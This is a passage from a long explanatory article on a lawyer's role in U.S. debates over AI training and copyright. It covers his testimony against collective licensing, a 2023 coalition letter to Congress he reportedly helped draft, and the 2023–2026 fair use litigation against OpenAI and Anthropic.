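Damle had also warned Congress against collective licensing, in which one body licenses the works of many owners and shares out the payments. He argued that it would replace fair use with "a rigid assumption that AI training is infringing", and that it would have to cover billions of works, far more than any similar scheme in American history.

Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and the other witness who defended fair use, added a practical problem. Streaming services can pay songwriters according to how often people play each song, but nobody can say how much of a model's output comes from Stephen King and how much from a Reddit post. He said that if developers paid by volume instead, everyone would get a cheque for two cents.

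How much each writer would receive depends on how much developers pay in total and how much that person wrote. Callison-Burch put the training data for a large language model at about a trillion words. If developers paid $1 billion for them, a 20-word post would earn two cents and a 100,000-word novel $100. A novelist might well refuse $100, but the sum is not too small to pay. Issa suggested paying the copyright industry as a whole when nobody could trace the money to individual owners.

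The creators disagreed with each other about licensing. Irwin thought collective licensing suited music, because songs and recordings already have identifying numbers and societies already collect royalties for them. Navarro opposed a compulsory licence because it would take away his right to refuse, but he could accept a blanket licence that let him opt out.

Baumgarten also had voluntary licensing in mind, and argued that it need not replace fair use, because the parties can account for fair use when they set the price and terms. As he understood it, the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses photocopying in the United States, did not charge libraries for certain copies they make for one another. Some foreign licences let users copy a small percentage of a book for free. He wrote that users also gain because they no longer have to guess how a court will rule or find every copyright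 owner.

This answers Damle's first objection only in part. A developer can turn down a voluntary licence and rely on fair use in court, but it wouldn't have that choice if Congress required a licence for all training. Damle was addressing what Congress might set up, so he and Baumgarten were partly arguing about different schemes.

The Copyright Clearance Center was already selling licences when publishers sued Texaco, although Baumgarten says the court rulings led to collective licensing. The court counted the publishers' lost licence fees as harm to their market, so licences for AI training could also help copyright owners in court. After the hearing, the Copyright Alliance, which represents owners, said such licences already existed for text and images, IPWatchdog reported.

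The idea is still under discussion. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar, called it "very attractive" when she introduced the subject at a conference in November 2025 (transcript in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics*, 2026). In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the federal government also discussed collective systems for copyright owners, but suggested that Congress should not decide when a developer needs a licence. That approach would avoid Damle's first objection but not the problem of scale.

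### The letter of 11 September

In September a coalition sent an open letter to every member of Congress, asking them not to pass new copyright restrictions on AI. One signatory published it the same day as *Generative AI and Copyright* (2023), on the website of his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. The signatories objected above all to proposals that would make developers get permission from "countless rightsholders". They argued that this would extend copyright to ideas and style, impose costs that new companies could not afford, and hand the American lead in AI to other countries. They wrote that courts could apply existing law to AI, and that trademark law and the right of publicity, which protects a person's name and likeness, could deal with deepfakes.

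Much of this matched Damle's testimony, including the comparison with photography. But the letter did not use the words "fair use" or discuss collective licensing, which exists so that users don't have to negotiate with many individual copyright owners.

Eleven organisations and twelve individuals signed. The organisations included the American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Creative Commons, Public Knowledge, the Authors Alliance, the free-market R Street Institute and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Eight of the individuals signed as professors, six of them in law. The professors included Callison-Burch and Eric Goldman, who had written about Apple's emoji case. Another signatory worked at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. The signatories described themselves as a coalition that included creators, but none of the individuals was listed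 as a novelist, artist or musician.

Damle's name appeared nowhere in the letter, but on 23 October Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that he had been behind it. Data in the public PDF listed "SDamle" as the author, and three signatories confirmed that he had helped to draft and circulate the letter. Two of them had first heard of it from him and signed at his invitation. He did not respond to Politico's repeated questions, and Latham told Law360 that he was not immediately available. Currier (2023) noted Bordelon's article the next day in *The fingerprints on a letter to Congress about AI*, and The Trichordist reposted a long extract.

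OpenAI told Politico that it had no part in commissioning or drafting the letter. Andreessen Horowitz also denied involvement, and signatories said they agreed with the text.

The file name and the three signatories' accounts together leave little doubt that Damle played a large part in the letter. The file name alone would be weak evidence, because it may show only whose computer produced the PDF. The American Prospect's *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (2025) goes further, saying that he wrote the letter. Nobody has shown that a client asked or paid him to do it. The Trichordist called the affair "Google policy washing", but offered no evidence that Google was involved.

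Even if Damle acted on his own, members of Congress had reason to want to know that a lawyer for OpenAI had helped write a letter that looked like the independent view of librarians, professors and campaigners. If the letter had named him, they could have taken his role into account.

Two of the signatories had made similar arguments to Congress themselves. Callison-Burch had asked it to keep fair use for AI training in his written statement for the May hearing (Callison-Burch, 2023). Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told a Senate subcommittee in July that training was typically fair use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the letter's wording also came from Callison-Burch. He had told the House in May, "AI systems learn how to use language. They learn facts about the world",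 and the letter repeats both sentences almost unchanged. Either he contributed to the draft or Damle borrowed from his testimony, which had followed Damle's own.

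## Defending OpenAI and Anthropic in court, 2023 to 2026

Damle has defended OpenAI in court since at least August 2023, three months after he testified to Congress. Latham & Watkins lists the suits by Sarah Silverman and The New York Times among his cases for the company. Both fair use briefs that OpenAI filed on 4 September 2026 list him second among Latham's four lawyers, after Andrew Gass. Two other firms share the defence. Joseph Gratz is listed first for Morrison & Foerster, and Robert Van Nest for Keker, Van Nest & Peters. Each brief names fourteen lawyers, so neither shows which arguments Damle wrote.

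Less is public about his work for Anthropic. Latham's profile does not describe his part in the music publishers' suit or mention *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors that led to one of the first rulings on AI training.

### The suits against OpenAI

Silverman and other authors sued OpenAI in July 2023. The Authors Guild followed in September, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December. Hendrix recounts that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 as multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles the pretrial work for related federal lawsuits.

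On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, which a court may grant without a trial when the material facts are not in genuine dispute. The motions concern seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's newer models are not at issue.

### The first rulings on AI training

Two federal judges in California had already ruled on whether a developer may train a language model on copyrighted books. Both decisions came in June 2025, and Damle's profile lists neither case. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. They agreed on two issues and differed on the other two:

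| Issue | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Training on books | Highly transformative | Highly transformative |
| Lost fees for training licences | Do not count as harm | Do not count as harm |
| Downloading pirated books | A separate use, and not a fair one | Part of the training, so fair |
| Market dilution | Does not count as harm | Could count, with enough evidence |

Market dilution is the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even when no single output copies theirs.

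Damle had told Congress in 2023 that training would generally be fair use, and both judges' findings on the first factor supported his view. He had compared training to human learning, and Alsup used similar reasoning when he wrote that the authors might as well complain about schools that teach children to write well.

The rulings fit less well with what Damle said about copying. He told Ted Lieu that downloading songs to train a model would be fair use, without distinguishing between lawful and pirated copies. Alsup made that distinction, calling piracy of books that a company could have bought "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company trained on them at once and then discarded them. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Chhabria took the opposite view of Meta's downloading of pirated books, because Meta did it to train its models.

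Chhabria's remarks on dilution are the bigger problem for Damle's prediction. Meta won on a thin record, but Chhabria wrote that training would not be fair use in most cases, because a model can produce endless competing books. Damle had said little to Congress about harm to the market.

Copyright owners have since won in a federal appeals court. ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, the legal database it meant to compete with. A trial court in Delaware rejected its fair use defence in 2025, and the Third Circuit also ruled against it on 29 September 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). The ruling shows that some AI training is not fair use, but Damle never claimed otherwise. Because the appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI, its ruling leaves open whether training generative AI is fair use,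 which is the question that matters to his clients. None of the three decisions binds Stein, who must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit.

### OpenAI's defence in the book cases

The book authors include John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI accepts for the purposes of the motion that it trained on at least one of the 212 books at issue. It argues that the training was fair use under all four factors.

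OpenAI's argument on the first factor, the purpose of the use, starts from how a model learns. The model takes an excerpt such as "drink red wine with" and estimates how likely each possible next word is, perhaps 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". Software compares the estimate with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. It repeats this millions of times. OpenAI then measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. The company says this test shows that its purpose was to capture general patterns of language, whereas the authors wrote their books for people to read.

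The test is good evidence that OpenAI did not intend its model to recite books. It doesn't settle whether the patterns consist only of facts and grammar, as Damle assumed in his testimony. The authors say that a model also learns their word choice, sentence structure and turns of phrase, which copyright can protect.

OpenAI relies heavily on how seldom ChatGPT outputs text copied from the books. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 copied or nearly copied passages, or about one per 1.4 million conversations. Twelve of the passages were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The authors' search found 31 instances in 108 million conversations.

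These figures are strong evidence that people don't use ChatGPT to read Grisham for free. But they cover only the 212 books, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT copies protected text in general. They also measure what users received with OpenAI's safeguards in place, which may be much less than the models had memorised. The authors' expert tested memorisation directly by giving the models passages from the books and telling them to continue. By OpenAI's account, 0.53% of more than 5.3 million attempts, or about 28,000, produced matching text. The longest match was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.6% of the novel. The plaintiffs in the Google Books case extracted 16% of a book and still lost.

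OpenAI's case is weakest on the second factor, the nature of the work, because most of the books are novels. It replies that it wanted only their unprotected elements and that this factor seldom decides a case. On the amount taken, it argues that training a useful model takes at least hundreds of billions of words, which makes copying whole books reasonable. It adds that the amount of text that reaches the public matters more than the amount copied. To limit what reaches the public, OpenAI says it removes duplicate passages from the training data, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters their output.

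OpenAI hired an economist, Gregory Leonard, to show that the authors' market had not suffered. He compared sales of more than 100 of the books with those of books OpenAI had not used for training, and found no statistically significant difference. According to OpenAI, the authors criticised his work but offered no sales analysis of their own. Leonard's result is useful evidence about famous authors up to now. It is much weaker evidence about unknown writers, whose readers may not care who wrote a book, and the thirteen authors are asking to represent a much larger class.

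### Pirated books, licence fees and dilution

According to the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded books in autumn 2018 from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that offers pirated copies, and other employees later downloaded more. OpenAI used the books to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The memorandum says that OpenAI changed the names of the two collections from "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" to "Books1" and "Books2" in its published paper on GPT-3, and that it deleted the files in 2022 because of legal concerns.

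The authors argue that the downloading was a separate use, which later training cannot excuse. They cite Alsup's ruling and the Supreme Court's decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which Damle had helped represent. They also cite the Texaco photocopying case, as Jon Baumgarten did when he answered Damle's testimony. OpenAI replies that it downloaded the books only for training, and that the Google Books court considered Google's scanning and its search engine together.

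That comparison is imperfect because Google scanned library books instead of downloading copies from a pirate site. OpenAI's better argument is that its case differs from *Bartz*, where Alsup had documents showing that Anthropic wanted a general library of books. OpenAI says no such evidence exists against it. The authors reply that OpenAI also put the books to other uses, but the details are redacted in the public version of their brief. The claim over the downloads may be their best chance of winning something, since they could recover damages for it even if they lose on training.

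They also argue that OpenAI did not need their particular books, because it could have built a working model without them. OpenAI answers that a model needs a huge amount of text, and that both California judges thought it reasonable to copy whole books for that purpose. Both points can be true, so the dispute is over whether a developer must justify copying each work or only the overall scale of its copying.

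The authors count more than 120 public deals between content owners and AI companies, and put the industry's spending on licences well above $1 billion. They rely again on the Texaco case, in which lost licence fees counted as harm. OpenAI calls the argument circular, since everyone who relies on fair use avoids paying a fee. Alsup and Chhabria agreed with the developers on this, and similar reasoning had defeated Apple, then Damle's client, in the Corellium appeal. OpenAI adds that finding and paying the owner of each work would cost more than the work is worth as training data. Damle had raised a similar objection to collective licensing in 2023. The deals now on record weaken that objection, at least for publishers with large catalogues.

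The authors' evidence on dilution includes research that found AI-written books among Amazon's top Kindle sellers and falling sales for books without AI text. They also quote Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing. In 2025, when Martin was already suing OpenAI, Gogineni tweeted that his "research mission" was for GPT models to write the last two books of Martin's series. This is awkward for OpenAI, which says its purpose was different from the authors', although one employee's tweets do not prove why the company trained models years earlier.

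OpenAI responds that copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. It argues that if a new novel takes none of Martin's expression, sales lost to it cannot count, even if there are a million such novels. The authors answer with Chhabria's view that indirect substitution is still substitution.

Both readings have support. The statute requires courts to consider the effect of "the use" on the market. Here the use is copying books to train a model, so a large number of novels from that model is arguably one of its effects. But the Second Circuit has discounted lost sales when they come from facts or other material that copyright does not protect. Neither side cites a decision from that court involving a machine that can write competing books in minutes. Stein could avoid the question by finding that these authors have not shown any loss.

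### The news publishers' 10.8 million works

Five groups of news plaintiffs are suing OpenAI: The New York Times, the publishers of the *Daily News* and seven other newspapers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and The Intercept. PPC Land (2026) reports that together they assert copyright in more than 10.8 million works. The Times alone claims about 6 million articles, dating back to 1928. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs' own experts trace only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works to its training data, and that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million or so.

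OpenAI filed a separate brief in these cases, its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim passages in 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. The company mainly argues that nobody owns the facts in a news story, so ChatGPT may report them in different words. This argument suits news better than novels, and it resembles what Damle told Congress about learning facts from books on Lincoln.

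The publishers also object to Browse, the feature that lets ChatGPT look up web pages. OpenAI says the publishers consented by not blocking it, which a website can do with two lines in a text file. Times employees discussed the feature in April 2023, but the newspaper did not fully block it until a year later. Even if Stein accepts this argument, it would cover only copies that Browse made before a publisher blocked it, and would not excuse training.

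According to PPC Land, the publishers say that OpenAI also obtained a collection of 1.8 million Times articles under a licence limited to non-commercial work on language. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800, to show how cheaply a model could flood the market. OpenAI replies that the Times has gained subscribers and revenue since ChatGPT appeared, and that an economist it hired found no effect on the plaintiffs' web traffic.

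The Times says the two California rulings do not apply to its case, because the plaintiffs in those cases did not show that AI output competed with their books. It also wants Stein to rely on decisions by higher courts, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*.

### The Justice Department and the friends of the court

The day before the motions, the Justice Department told Stein that training a language model on copyrighted text is highly transformative. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) summarises the filing. The department wants courts to judge training and any copied output separately. It also rejects market dilution as a theory of harm, saying that harm requires output that replaces a work's protected expression. It warns that compulsory payment for training could slow American AI development and favour large companies that can afford to pay.

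The filing does not bind Stein, but it gives OpenAI the executive branch's support on the two issues the company most needs to win. The government's lawyers are not neutral, since the administration's policy is to promote AI. The Copyright Office was more cautious in its May 2025 report on AI training, so two of Damle's former employers disagree about the defence he is now making.

On 6 November Stein approved 56 briefs from "friends of the court", outsiders who want to advise a judge on a case. Record companies, publishers, and unions of actors and writers backed the plaintiffs, as did the filmmaker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The supporters of OpenAI and Microsoft included five organisations that had signed the 2023 letter Damle helped draft: the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, the American Library Association, the Authors Alliance and the Chamber of Progress.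 Matthew Sag, who had also signed the letter, supported neither side.

Axios reported in September that Stein would probably decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

### The music publishers against Anthropic

Concord, Universal Music Publishing Group and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to 499 songs. They object to Anthropic training its model, Claude, on the lyrics and to Claude reproducing them. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026) sets out the history. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that required Anthropic to keep "guardrails" against lyrics in Claude's output. In March she refused the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained Anthropic while the case continued. She reasoned that money could make up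 for any harm. The decision was a practical victory for Anthropic, but she did not rule that training was fair use.

The publishers moved for partial summary judgment in March 2026. They want Lee to rule that neither the training nor the output was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic filed its own motion in April, arguing that training on the lyrics was transformative and that the publishers have no right to a market in training licences. Anthropic also quotes Universal, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue", according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

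That statement helps Anthropic on present harm, but the fourth factor also covers harm to a potential market. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic said in its September reply that it had needed essentially all the public text on the web and had collected lyrics only as a byproduct. This supports Anthropic's account of its purpose but doesn't explain why a company that knew its data contained lyrics could not have removed or licensed them.

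Damle had conceded to Congress that a model might exceed fair use if it simply printed a song's lyrics. Apart from fair use, Anthropic argues that the direct infringer in such cases is the person who prompts Claude, and that in many of the publishers' examples that person was the publishers' own agent. The publishers had dropped their claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by others, so if Lee accepts this argument, they may have no claim left over the output.

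Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. She appeared open to the fair use defence and said "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She sounded less receptive on 30 October, when she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her remarks do not reliably indicate the result, because a new lyric that mixes many influences raises a different question from a copied verse.

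The same publishers sued Anthropic again in January 2026, seeking more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs and the company's alleged use of pirate libraries. On 4 November, Lee dismissed some claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claims over training and pirated lyrics. As of early December 2026, she does not appear to have ruled on fair use in the 499-song case.
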